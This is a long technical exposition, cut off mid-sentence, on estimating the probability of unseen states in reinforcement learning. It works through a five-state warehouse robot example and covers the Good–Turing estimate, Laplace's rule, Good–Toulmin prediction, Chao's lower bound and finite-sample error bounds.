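# Out-of-Distribution States in Reinforcement Learning: Estimating and Bounding the Probability of the Unseen

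## States, visits and what it means for a state to be unseen

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its experience is finite and, in most environments of practical interest, covers only part of what can happen, so the agent eventually meets a situation that it never met in training. Statisticians study how often this will happen as the missing mass problem, in which they use a sample to estimate the total probability of everything the sample does not contain.

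### A robot with five locations

The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. A state is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose its next action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

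Our example is a warehouse robot with five states: dock, aisle, shelf, charger and side corridor. It can wait or drive toward the shelf, the charger or the dock, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the shelf. Driving toward the shelf takes it from the dock into the aisle. From the aisle, the same action takes it to the shelf 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, a pallet blocks the way and the robot ends up in the side corridor. Driving from the aisle to the charger or the dock always works.

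A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Suppose that at the dock the robot waits with probability 0.5 and otherwise sets off toward the shelf. In the aisle it continues toward the shelf with probability 0.8 and turns off to the charger with probability 0.2. From anywhere else it returns to the dock.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the policy's probability of each action and the probability of each transition. If the robot starts at the dock, one trajectory (dock, aisle, shelf) has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.38, and another (dock, aisle, side corridor) has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02.

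The robot's visitation distribution is the fraction of steps it spends in each state in the long run. A round trip takes an average of two steps at the dock, one in the aisle and one at the shelf, the charger or the side corridor. The dock accounts for 0.5 of all steps, the aisle for 0.25, the shelf for 0.19, the charger for 0.05 and the side corridor for 0.01.

Much of the theory uses a discounted version. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, weight visits in the same way. Counting steps from zero, the discounted visitation probability of a state s is

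d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × Pr(the agent is in s at step t).

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes the probabilities sum to one. If the robot starts at the dock and stops after each recorded step with probability 1 − γ, the discounted distribution gives the probability that it stops in each place. For γ = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.539 for the dock, 0.243 for the aisle, 0.166 for the shelf, 0.044 for the charger and 0.009 for the corridor, so the distribution is weighted toward the starting state. The numbers below are for the long-run distribution.

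The visitation distribution depends on the policy and the starting conditions as well as on the warehouse. A robot whose policy never turns off to the charger visits the charger with probability zero. The training distribution is the visitation distribution during learning, and the test distribution is the one during later use.

Often the agent cannot see its state. If the aisle and the side corridor look identical to the robot's camera, the robot cannot tell where it is from the image alone, and the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The usual solution is to let the action depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Mustakim and Lehnert treat each such history as a state. This restores the Markov property but greatly increases the number of states. With four distinguishable images and four actions, there are up to 4^21, or about 4 trillion, histories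 of ten actions. Most of them never occur, but nearly every history the agent encounters will be new to it unless it groups them.

### How many unseen states, and how probable

Suppose the training sample consists of n recorded states. The unseen states are those that do not occur in it, and the unseen mass is the sum of their probabilities. This is also the chance that the next independent draw from the same distribution is an unseen state. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give the example of an alphabet with four letters, a, b, c and d. After the sample "b c b", the unseen mass is p(a) + p(d). If a short record of the robot shows only the dock, the aisle and the shelf, two states are unseen, and their mass is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.

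The unseen mass depends on the sample as well as on the distribution, unlike the robot's average speed, which depends only on the distribution. Two engineers who run the same robot under the same policy for the same time can therefore get different unseen masses without either being wrong.

The unseen mass can be arbitrarily small even when many states are unseen, and it can be close to 1 when only one is. If an agent has a million unseen states whose probabilities add up to 0.001, it will meet one of them about once in a thousand independent draws. An agent with a single unseen state of probability 0.2 will meet it about once in five draws. A state that common could plausibly be missed by chance only in a small sample. Ten independent draws miss it about 11% of the time, and a hundred miss it about twice in ten billion tries. If it is missing from a large sample, the sample almost certainly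 came from a different distribution.

The number of unseen states also depends heavily on how finely someone describes the world. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses motion-sensor recordings of two people, cut into 1,533 short windows. Described by activity alone, the windows fell into 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. A finer description can also raise the unseen mass, since a familiar state may split into parts, some of which the sample lacks. But listing a million extra states that never occur would add a million to the number of unseen states without changing the unseen mass.

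### Four uses of "out of distribution"

Researchers often call all of this "out of distribution", but the term is ambiguous. Farquhar and Gal argue in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that this ambiguity lets people believe they have made general progress when their results hold only in limited cases. For unseen states, the term covers four situations that call for different responses.

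| Situation | Probability in training | Occurrences in the sample | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent by chance | Above zero | None | The robot's record happens to contain no visit to the side corridor |
| Rare | Very low | None or a few | The robot meets a forklift in the side corridor, which happened once in a year of training |
| Impossible in training | Zero | None | A second hall, whose door stayed locked throughout training |
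| Familiar but changed | Above zero | Some | The aisle, after cleaners have waxed the floor and the robot slides into the corridor 30% of the time |

A state can be missing from the data by chance, even if the world hasn't changed. If each independent draw from the robot's visitation distribution has a 1% chance of landing in the side corridor, a hundred draws miss it with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. Pal and colleagues stress that a test for distribution shift can correctly report "no shift" in this case, while the system still has no experience of many valid states. More data from the same source eventually fixes the problem.

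A state is rare if it has a low probability under the distribution, whether or not it appears in the sample. Meeting the forklift is rare, for example, even though the robot has seen it happen. Visiting a rare state isn't necessarily unusual either, because if a million states are equally probable, every visit is to a state with a probability of one in a million.

More training of the same kind does not help with a state that is impossible in training. Mustakim and Lehnert study an agent that searches a grid for a goal, guided only by "warm" and "cold" signals. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and farther away in testing. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) expresses the general difficulty mathematically. Where the training distribution has zero probability, the relation it defines between input and outcome is arbitrary, so even perfect knowledge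 of that distribution does not determine the correct relation there. The locked hall and the side corridor both have a count of zero, so we cannot distinguish them from the sample alone. But the corridor adds 0.01 to the unseen mass under the training distribution, while the hall adds nothing. Once someone unlocks the door, a robot with a tiny unseen mass under the training distribution could spend its whole day in unseen states.

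An agent can do badly in familiar states even when the unseen mass is zero. On the waxed floor, the robot recognises every location but misjudges what its actions will do. How often the robot visits each state can also change. If an ageing battery sends it to the charger on 30% of steps instead of 5%, a bad habit at the charger does six times as much harm. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) locates such changes in five places: the starting states, the observations, how the agent's chosen actions are carried out, the transitions and the rewards. Under its definition, a shift requires a change in at least one of these, so a gap between the states in a dataset and the states that a newly learned policy visits does not qualify, although other researchers call that gap a distributional shift.

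Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish more coarsely between "sensory" anomalies, which change what the agent observes (such as a smudge on a camera lens), and "semantic" ones, which change how the environment behaves (such as altered gravity). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives night operation after daytime training as an example of the first kind and a change in tyre friction as an example of the second. The row of the table that a sensory change belongs to depends on how the state is described. A familiar location stays familiar at night if the state is the robot's location, but if the state is the camera image, the dark images may have been impossible in training.

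Counting observations can miss a change altogether. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts 70% of its runs on the left and 30% on the right, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later the proportions are reversed, but the camera now shows a mirror image, so the agent still observes "left" at the start of 70% of its runs.

### The expected unseen mass

For independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average size of the unseen mass follows in three steps. A single draw misses a state of probability p with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If they miss it, the state adds p to the unseen mass, and otherwise it adds nothing, so its average contribution is p(1 − p)^n. Averages add up even when the quantities depend on each other, as the counts of different states do. Therefore

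expected unseen mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n, summed over all states.

For a hundred independent draws from the robot's distribution, the expected unseen mass is 0.01 × 0.99^100 + 0.05 × 0.95^100, plus negligible terms for the other three states, or about 0.004. No single sample has an unseen mass of 0.004. The corridor is missing from 37% of samples, so their unseen mass is at least 0.01, and nearly all the other samples have an unseen mass of zero.

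With k equally probable states the formula shrinks to (1 − 1/k)^n. Compare 1,000 such states with a skewed distribution, in which one state has probability 0.9 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.1 equally:

| Draws | Uniform: expected mass | Uniform: expected number unseen | Skewed: expected mass | Skewed: expected number unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 905 | 0.099 | 989 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 368 | 0.090 | 904 |
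| 5,000 | 0.0067 | 7 | 0.061 | 606 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.037 | 367 |

After 1,000 draws, the skewed distribution has more than twice as many unseen states as the other distribution but only a quarter as much unseen mass. By 5,000 draws, it has more of both. Its common state keeps the unseen mass low from the start, but its rare states take very long to turn up.

*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) bounds the expected unseen mass. The term p(1 − p)^n is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), because a more probable state is likely to be in the sample already and a less probable one adds little when it is missing. It follows that with k states the expected unseen mass is at most k/(en), where e is about 2.718, and for n up to k it is at most e^(−n/k). The uniform distribution has the largest expected unseen mass up to roughly k + √(2k) draws, which is about 1,045 for 1,000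 states. Beyond that, the worst case is one heavy state and k − 1 equally light ones. The skewed distribution above has this shape, and at 10,000 draws its expected unseen mass is 0.0367, just below the bound of 0.0368.

These upper bounds require a known, finite number of states. Berend and Kontorovich proved that no general rate exists when there are infinitely many states. For any sequence that falls to zero, however slowly, some distribution has an expected unseen mass above it at every sample size.

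### Why observed frequencies give no answer

Using the formula requires the state probabilities, which the agent does not have. The obvious substitute is the empirical frequency, the number of times a state occurs in the sample divided by n. This is zero for every unseen state, so the estimated unseen mass is zero for any sample size. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) calls this "the trivial answer of 0".

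For any state chosen in advance, the empirical frequency is right on average over many samples, because it is too low in some and too high in others. But the unseen states are not chosen in advance. They are by definition the states whose frequency in the sample is zero, so the estimate misses all of their probability. The frequencies of the states that do occur are together too high by the same amount. Lee and Böhme (2024) show in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that a state of probability p has an average frequency of p/(1 − (1 − p)^n) among the samples of n independent draws that contain it. For the side corridor and 100 draws, that is 0.016 instead of 0.01.

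In practice, it is easy to make the mistake of treating empirical frequencies as probabilities, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero. Pal and colleagues extend the unseen mass to the probability of all states with fewer than τ occurrences, and report about 95% for τ = 5 under a fine description of their sensor data. They present this as a Good–Turing method but write that they calculated their results from empirical frequencies. Unseen states then contribute nothing to the 95%, and for τ = 1, where the quantity is the unseen mass itself, the same calculation gives zero on any data.

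Adding a little probability to every state does not fix the approach. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) describes the oldest such correction, Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of every state, including those with a count of zero. With 1,000 states and 1,000 draws, each unseen state receives a probability of 1/2,000. The uniform distribution in the table has 368 unseen states, so the rule gives an unseen mass of 0.184, half the true value. The skewed distribution has 904, so the rule gives 0.452, five times the true value. Laplace's rule assigns the same probability to each unseen state in both cases, but no single value is right for every distribution. The rule also requires the total number of states, which an agent in a new environment seldom knows. The Good–Turing estimate instead uses the number of singletons, the states that occur exactly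 once in the sample, and needs neither a fixed probability per unseen state nor the total number of states.

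## The Good–Turing estimate of unseen probability

Suppose an agent has recorded twenty independent draws from its visitation distribution. State A occurs six times, B five times, C four times and D twice, while E, F and G occur once each. We want the probability that the twenty-first draw will be a state not yet seen.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

The twenty-first draw has not happened yet, but we can run the same test on the draws we have. Remove one observation and check whether its state occurs among the other nineteen. If we take out one of the six As, five remain, so that observation would not have been new. The same holds for every B, C and D. If we take out E, the other nineteen draws contain no E, so it would have been new, and likewise for F and G. Three of the twenty removals give a new state, which makes the estimated probability 3/20, or 0.15. A removed observation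 is new exactly when its state is a singleton, so in general

Good–Turing estimate = number of singletons / n.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, describes this as leave-one-out cross-validation, a general technique in which each data point is used to test a prediction made from only the other points.

Removing one draw at a time also shows that the Good–Turing estimate is exactly unbiased for a sample of n − 1. Each removal leaves n − 1 independent draws and one extra draw from the same distribution. The probability that the extra draw is new is the expected unseen mass after n − 1 draws, and averaging over all n removals does not change this expected value. Direct calculation gives the same result. A state of probability p is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and summing over all states gives Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), the expected unseen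 mass after n − 1 draws.

For the full sample of n draws, the estimate is slightly too high on average, because the last draw can only shrink the unseen mass. The average excess is Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−1), which is at most 0.019 for twenty draws and 0.0004 for a thousand, whatever the distribution.

An estimate can be right on average and still be wrong in most samples. In samples of a hundred draws from the warehouse robot's distribution, 37% miss the side corridor. These nearly always give an estimate of 0, although their unseen mass is at least 0.01. Another 37% contain the corridor exactly once and give an estimate of at least 0.01, although their unseen mass is nearly always 0. The estimate is correct in only about a quarter of samples because so few states could be singletons. With hundreds of rare states, the errors from individual states largely cancel out.

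Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). He credited the formula to Alan Turing, who had suggested it years earlier with an intuitive argument, and warned that it works less well with fewer singletons. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025), the formula came out of Turing and Good's codebreaking work at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In one of Good's examples, a sample of 43,989 words from American newspapers contained 6,001 distinct words, of which 2,976 occurred once. By the formula, a foreigner who learned all 6,001 would still meet an unknown word about once in every fifteen words.

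Good's formula also covers states that the agent has seen. Φᵣ is the number of states that occur exactly r times in the sample, so Φ₁ is the number of singletons. A removed observation's state occurs r times among the remaining observations exactly when it occurs r + 1 times in the full sample. The states that occur r times therefore have an estimated total probability of (r + 1)Φ₍ᵣ₊₁₎/n. In our sample, the three singletons together get 2 × 1/20 = 0.10, less than their empirical frequency of 0.15. Adding the 0.15 for unseen states gives an estimated probability of 0.25 that the next state has fewer than two earlier visits, which matters for an agent that needs more than one visit to learn what to do.

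For higher counts, the raw formula gives poor estimates in small samples. No state occurs three times, so D, which occurs twice, gets a probability of zero. The formula also assigns 4 × 1/20 = 0.20 to states that occur three times, even though there are none. Good therefore smoothed the numbers Φ₁, Φ₂, Φ₃, … before using them. This problem mostly doesn't affect the estimate of the unseen mass, which depends only on Φ₁.

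### What the alternatives assume

Three methods give three different answers for the same twenty draws:

| Method | Calculation | Unseen mass | What it assumes, besides independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical frequency | 0/20 | 0 | The sample already contains every state that can occur |
| Laplace's add-one rule | 3 × 1/30 | 0.10 | There are exactly ten states, and all distributions over them are equally plausible beforehand |
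| Good–Turing | 3/20 | 0.15 | Nothing about the number of states or their probabilities |

With ten states, Laplace's rule raises the total count from 20 to 30, so each of the three unseen states gets probability 1/30, for a total of 0.1. This total depends heavily on the assumed number of states. It is 13/40, or 0.325, with twenty states and 93/120, or 0.775, with a hundred. It also depends on the constant added to each state's count. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule adds one half instead of one, which gives a total of 1.5/25, or 0.06, with ten states.

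Good objected that such rules also ignore most of the evidence in the counts. Suppose six states had occurred three times each and a seventh twice. There are again twenty draws and seven distinct states, so Laplace's rule still gives 0.10. But every observed state has now occurred more than once, which suggests that few remain unseen, and the Good–Turing estimate drops to 0.

Adding a constant is nevertheless common. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, report that linguists and speech researchers do it to avoid zero estimates. Orlitsky and Suresh (2015), in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, point out that such rules are nearly optimal for the worst-case distribution but often perform poorly in practice. Laplace's rule is reasonable if an engineer knows that there are ten states and has no reason to expect some of them to be rare.

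The Good–Turing estimate works only if the removed observation is representative of the next one. Successive states on one trajectory are not independent. According to *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024), the known conditions under which the estimate works for such states are restrictive.

### Predicting how many new states will turn up

An unseen mass of 0.15 could belong to one state or to a thousand. An engineer deciding whether more training is worthwhile may want to know how many new states that training would reveal. Biologists faced this question first. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) recounts that the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in British Malaya for two years, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip might find.

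Good and Toulmin (1956), in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, gave a general answer. Suppose the further sample is t times as large as the first. For a rare state of probability p, the chance that n draws miss it is about e^(−np), and the chance that the next tn draws then find it is about 1 − e^(−tnp). Expanding the second factor as a power series gives

e^(−np) × [tnp − (tnp)²/2! + (tnp)³/3! − …].

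The first term is t times the chance that the state occurs exactly once in the original sample, the second is t² times the chance that it occurs exactly twice, and so on. Summing over all states turns these chances into the expected values of Φ₁, Φ₂ and the rest. Replacing the expected values with the observed numbers gives the Good–Toulmin prediction:

new states ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − t⁴Φ₄ + …

In our sample, Φ₁ is 3, Φ₂, Φ₄, Φ₅ and Φ₆ are 1 each, and the others are 0. For another twenty draws, t is 1 and the prediction is 3 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 new state. For a single further draw, t is 1/20 and the series gives 0.1475, almost the same as the Good–Turing estimate of 0.15. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. Applied to all his counts, the series predicts about 75 new species from another two years of trapping.

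A prediction from twenty draws is very rough. The series gives 1.2 new states for ten further draws but only 1 for twenty, although the true average cannot fall as draws are added. Eriksson derived a margin of error for t up to 1. The estimated variance is the predicted number of new states plus t^(2r) for each state seen r times. For t = 1, this is 1 + 7 = 8, so a 95% interval runs from 1 − 5.5 to 1 + 5.5, or in practice from zero to six new states. This interval is only a guide, because the theory behind it requires large samples. Eriksson also shows that for t up to 1, the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Toulmin prediction (the average squared gap between prediction and truth) is at most twice the best any method can achieve.

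The prediction becomes unreliable when t exceeds 1, meaning that the further sample is larger than the original. For forty further draws, t is 2 and the series becomes 6 − 4 + 0 − 16 + 32 − 64 = −46 new states. The factor t^r grows exponentially with r, so the most common states dominate the result, even though they carry almost no information about the unseen ones. State A alone contributes −64. If one of the five Bs had been an A instead, the prediction for forty draws would have been 98, while the prediction for twenty draws would still have been 1.

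Good and Toulmin knew this and used a standard technique for summing alternating series. They considered it practical up to about five times the original sample size, but found no useful bound on its error. Truncating the series does not help either, because the answer depends on where it is truncated. For t = 2, the first term is 6, the first two terms sum to 2, the first four to −14, and the first five to 18.

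Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, choose the cut-off at random and average over all possible choices, so that errors of opposite sign largely cancel. This is done by multiplying the term for Φᵣ by the probability that the random cut-off is at least r, which gives later terms less weight. In the version that Eriksson describes as the best known, the cut-off has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For our sample and t = 2, the cut-off is the number of heads in a single toss of a fair coin. Only the first term remains, with a weight of 0.5, so the estimate is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 new states.

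No method can predict reliably over a longer horizon than this one without further assumptions. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu proved that reliable prediction is possible only while the horizon t, measured in multiples of the original sample, grows no faster than the logarithm of the sample size n. Increasing the sample from a thousand draws to a million therefore only doubles the horizon.

Within that horizon, Eriksson found better weights by directly minimising a bound on the worst-case error. One test used 1,000 draws to predict how many new outcomes would appear in about 5,000 more, with nominal 95% intervals. For words drawn at random from *Hamlet*, the intervals contained the true number 95.5% of the time with the new weights, compared with 14.7% for the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator. With 5,000 equally probable outcomes, the new method's intervals contained the true number only 78% of the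 time, because they ignore bias.

Predicting further ahead requires assuming a shape for the distribution. If the number of states with probability above x grows like x^(−α) as x shrinks, a simple prediction for the number of new states is S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), where S is the number of distinct states so far. Eriksson estimates α by Φ₁/S. In our sample this is 3/7, which predicts 2.4 new states after another twenty draws and 128 after another 19,980. The second prediction depends almost entirely on the assumed power law, and twenty draws cannot show whether the law holds that far out.

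### A lower bound on the number of unseen states, but no upper bound

Estimating the total number of unseen states is the limiting case of this problem, where the further sample grows without end. Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993), in *Estimating the Number of Species*, list similar questions from other fields, such as how many dies an ancient mint used for a coin issue and how many words an author knew.

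The statistician Anne Chao showed in 1984 that the counts support a lower bound. Using the same approximation as above, write λ = np for a state's expected count. The expected number of unseen states is Σ e^(−λ), the expected number of singletons is Σ λe^(−λ), and twice the expected number of states seen twice is Σ λ²e^(−λ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first sum times the third is at least the square of the second. Hence

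expected number of unseen states ≥ (expected Φ₁)² / (2 × expected Φ₂).

Equality holds when all states are equally probable. Variation in their probabilities makes the true number larger than the bound.

With a small correction factor of (n − 1)/n, the estimate for our sample is 0.95 × 9/2, or about 4.3 unseen states. This is more than the three that Laplace's rule assumed, but it doesn't refute that assumption, because the inequality holds for expected values and a single sample can overshoot. D is the only state that occurs twice, so the estimate depends on that one state. A common variant, which also works when no state occurs twice, replaces Φ₁² with Φ₁(Φ₁ − 1) and Φ₂ with Φ₂ + 1, and gives only 1.4. In a sample with hundreds of singletons and pairs, the two versions would give nearly the same estimate.

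There is no corresponding upper bound on the number of states. Suppose the seven observed states are the only ones, and we then reduce each of their probabilities by 1% and divide the freed 0.01 among a million new states. The probability that twenty draws include none of the new states is 0.99^20, or 82%. The new distribution therefore produces our exact sample 82% as often as the original, so the sample barely helps us tell which is right. The same holds for a billion new states, or any other number. But the unseen mass differs by only 0.01 between the two distributions, which is why we can estimate it without knowing how many states there are.

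An upper bound on the number of unseen states requires an assumption about the smallest probability a state can have. If every state has a probability of at least 0.01, there can be at most 100 states, and an unseen mass of 0.15 can include at most 15 of them. This minimum cannot be determined from the sample, so it must come from another source, such as a simulator whose designer set the probability of each random event.

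Good illustrated the difficulty with a light-trap catch of 15,609 moths from 240 species. Thirty-five species were caught only once, which gives an estimated unseen mass of about 0.002, with a standard error of roughly 15% of that value. But if there were 1,000 species in all, the distribution fitted to the counts would give the rarest a frequency of about one in a trillion, and confirming this would take a sample of some ten trillion moths. Good considered both the smallest frequency and the total number of species "largely metaphysical" in most applications.

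### Improving on Good–Turing

Acharya, Bao and colleagues calculated that, for large samples of size n, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass has a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.608/n, and that no estimator can have a worst-case error below 0.570/n. Another estimator can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most about 6%. Larger reductions are possible on distributions other than the worst one.

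Lee and Böhme look for such gains separately for each sample. They start from an exact formula for the expected unseen mass, in which Good–Turing is the first term:

expected Φ₁/n − expected Φ₂/C(n,2) + expected Φ₃/C(n,3) − …

Here C(n,r) is the number of ways to choose r draws from n, and the formula ends with a remainder that is usually tiny. With the observed numbers, our sample gives 0.145 instead of 0.15. The extra terms remove nearly all of the bias, but in Lee and Böhme's tests the mean squared error stayed about the same, because most of that error comes from chance variation between samples.

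They therefore searched the formula's many equivalent forms, each of which gives a different estimator, for the one with the lowest estimated error. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to candidates and keeps the best. To estimate the errors, the algorithm builds an approximate distribution from the sample, using Good–Turing for the unseen mass and Chao's formula for the number of unseen states.

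Lee and Böhme tested this search on six kinds of distribution with 200 states each, with 100 runs per setting. On average, the mean squared error was 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 draws, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400. It exceeded Good–Turing's only for the most skewed distribution with 100 draws, where it was 103%. The practical gain is modest. For 200 equally probable states and 200 draws, where the unseen mass is about 0.37, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) fell from 0.034 to 0.030. The search takes about seven minutes per sample, and an estimator found for one distribution can do much worse on another.

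In *Generalized Good-Turing Improves Missing Mass Estimation*, Painsky (2023) instead seeks better guarantees in advance. The paper places Good–Turing in a family of estimators with adjustable parameters, derives an upper bound on their mean squared error and chooses the parameters that minimise this bound. If the number of states has a known upper limit, choosing the parameters numerically improves the guarantee significantly. If there is no limit, an explicit formula still gives a better guarantee than the standard estimate. An engineer who knows an upper limit on the number of states but nothing about their probabilities can therefore use that limit without adopting Laplace's stronger assumption.

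Han and colleagues estimate the probability of every state, rather than only the total for the unseen ones. Their method treats the states' expected counts as if they came from an unknown distribution. It fits that distribution by non-parametric maximum likelihood, which considers distributions of any shape and picks the one that makes the observed counts most likely. A state seen r times then gets a probability proportional to (r + 1)f(r + 1)/f(r), where f(r) is the fitted probability that a state occurs r times. This is Good's formula with fitted values in place of the raw numbers Φᵣ. The fitted values vary smoothly, so a state like D no longer gets zero probability, and a state with more visits always gets a higher probability than one with fewer.

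They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a state's true probability and q its estimate. Their benchmark is an ideal estimator that is given the true probabilities but not which state each belongs to. The new method's worst-case excess error over this benchmark shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), the best possible rate. For a common modified version of Good–Turing, it shrinks no faster than roughly n^(−1/2). The proven bound for the new method contains the fourteenth power of a logarithm, so at realistic sample sizes the experiments are better evidence of its accuracy than the theorem.

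In those experiments, the new method beat modified Good–Turing over a wide range of sample sizes on the words of *Hamlet* and *The Fellowship of the Ring* and on US census data, including 162,254 surnames. On artificial data with a few common and many rare outcomes, Good–Turing did better on small samples but worse as the sample grew. Han and colleagues also fitted the distribution to *Hamlet* alone and applied it to a fifth of each of 38 other Shakespeare plays. The fitted distribution beat modified Good–Turing on 32 of them, but did not generalize to Tolkien.

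The divergence adds up errors over all states, so these results do not show that the method estimates the unseen mass better. The fit also includes every state with a count of zero, so unlike Good–Turing, it requires the total number of states.

Braams (2026), in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, considers a case with more information, in which each sampled state reveals its relative probability. This is common in statistical physics, where a formula gives the weight of any single configuration but there are too many configurations to add up. The unknown is Z, the total weight of all states. Once the weights of the seen states are known, the exact number of times each one turned up is just noise. Braams therefore replaces the observed number of singletons with the number one would expect given the weights. Under the usual approximation, Z solves

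Z = Σ w / (1 − e^(−nw/Z)), summed over the seen states,

where w is a state's weight. The denominator is the probability that the sample contains the state, so each seen state also stands in for similar ones that the sample missed. Suppose our seven states reveal weights of 6, 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 20. The equation then gives Z ≈ 22.8, so the unseen mass is 2.8/22.8, or 0.12. With these weights, one would expect 2.4 singletons rather than the three that occurred.

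An agent that learns by trial and error usually does not observe such weights. Even with the weights, the method depends on repeated visits. If every sampled state is a singleton, the equation has no finite solution and the estimated unseen mass is 1, as it is with Good–Turing.

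## How accurate an estimate from finite samples can be

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers add its load and any obstacles in its way to the state description, then record 10,000 independent draws from its visitation distribution. Fifty states occur once, 20 twice and 180 more often. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 50/10,000, or 0.005. There are three common ways to express how far this estimate may be from the true value.

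The mean squared error is the squared difference between the estimate and the unseen mass, averaged over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. Its square root is the typical error. A high-probability interval has a margin around the estimate wide enough to include the unseen mass in at least, say, 95% of samples. The relative error is the difference divided by the unseen mass. If the true unseen mass is 0.004 and the estimate differs from it by 0.001, the relative error is 25%.

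A safety claim such as "at most 1% of the robot's visits are to unseen states" needs only an upper bound that holds with high probability. A small mean squared error is not enough, because it allows an occasional large underestimate. Relative error matters when the tolerable risk is tiny. An interval with a margin of 0.01 is too wide to distinguish an unseen mass of 0.000001 from one of 0.0001, but a fleet that makes a million visits a day would encounter about one unseen state a day in the first case and about a hundred in the second.

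### The typical error

Rajaraman and colleagues derived a formula for the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate in large samples:

mean squared error ≈ (1/n) × [g(1 − g) + 2Φ₂/n].

Here g is the expected value of the estimate and Φ₂ is the expected number of states that occur exactly twice. If we replace the expected values with the observed ones, the formula gives (0.005 + 0.004)/10,000 for the robot's sample. The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.001, which is a fifth of the estimate.

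At n = 10,000, the typical error is at most about 0.0078, the square root of the worst-case value of 0.608/n from the previous section. The worst case is a uniform distribution over about 1.17n states, or 11,700. The unseen mass is then about 0.43, so the error is less than 2% of it. With a hundred times as much data, the maximum typical error falls to about 0.00078.

Acharya, Bao and colleagues identified this worst case in *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* but left out most of the proof. Skorski (2021) proved it rigorously in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* and extended the result to a limited number of states. If the engineers know there are at most 1,000 states, the worst typical error at n = 10,000 falls from 0.0078 to 0.0029. With at most 100 states, it is 0.0009. The worst distribution in these cases has one dominant state, and the others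 share the remaining probability equally.

Every estimator has a worst-case error of at least order 1/√n. Rajaraman and colleagues show this with a distribution in which one state has probability p, at least one half, and a very large number of other states share the remaining probability. The states in the sample account for a negligible part of that remainder, so the unseen mass is almost exactly 1 − p. Estimating it is then as hard as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses, for which the worst-case mean squared error is at least about 0.25/n.

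Acharya and colleagues obtained their higher limit of 0.570/n in 2018 by considering only uniform distributions. For these distributions, the number of distinct states in the sample contains all the useful information, and they found the best way to use it. At n = 10,000, any estimator therefore has a worst-case typical error of at least 0.0075, only about 3% below Good–Turing's.

### Intervals that hold for every distribution

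The error in the estimate of the unseen mass is the sum of three differences: between the estimate and its own average, between that average and the average unseen mass, and between the average unseen mass and the unseen mass of this particular sample.

The first two differences are easy to bound. For the first, replacing one draw changes the counts of at most two states, so it changes the estimate by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which covers functions that no single draw can change much, then implies that the estimate falls short of its average by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. The second difference is at most 1/n.

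The third is harder, because a single draw can matter a great deal. If a state of probability 0.1 occurs once in the sample, replacing that draw raises the unseen mass by 0.1. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, avoided this problem by setting a threshold above which the sample almost certainly contains every state. Only the states below the threshold can then affect the unseen mass. Their first two-sided interval has a margin of 0.79 at n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, which is nearly useless. A separate argument gave them a much better upper limit:

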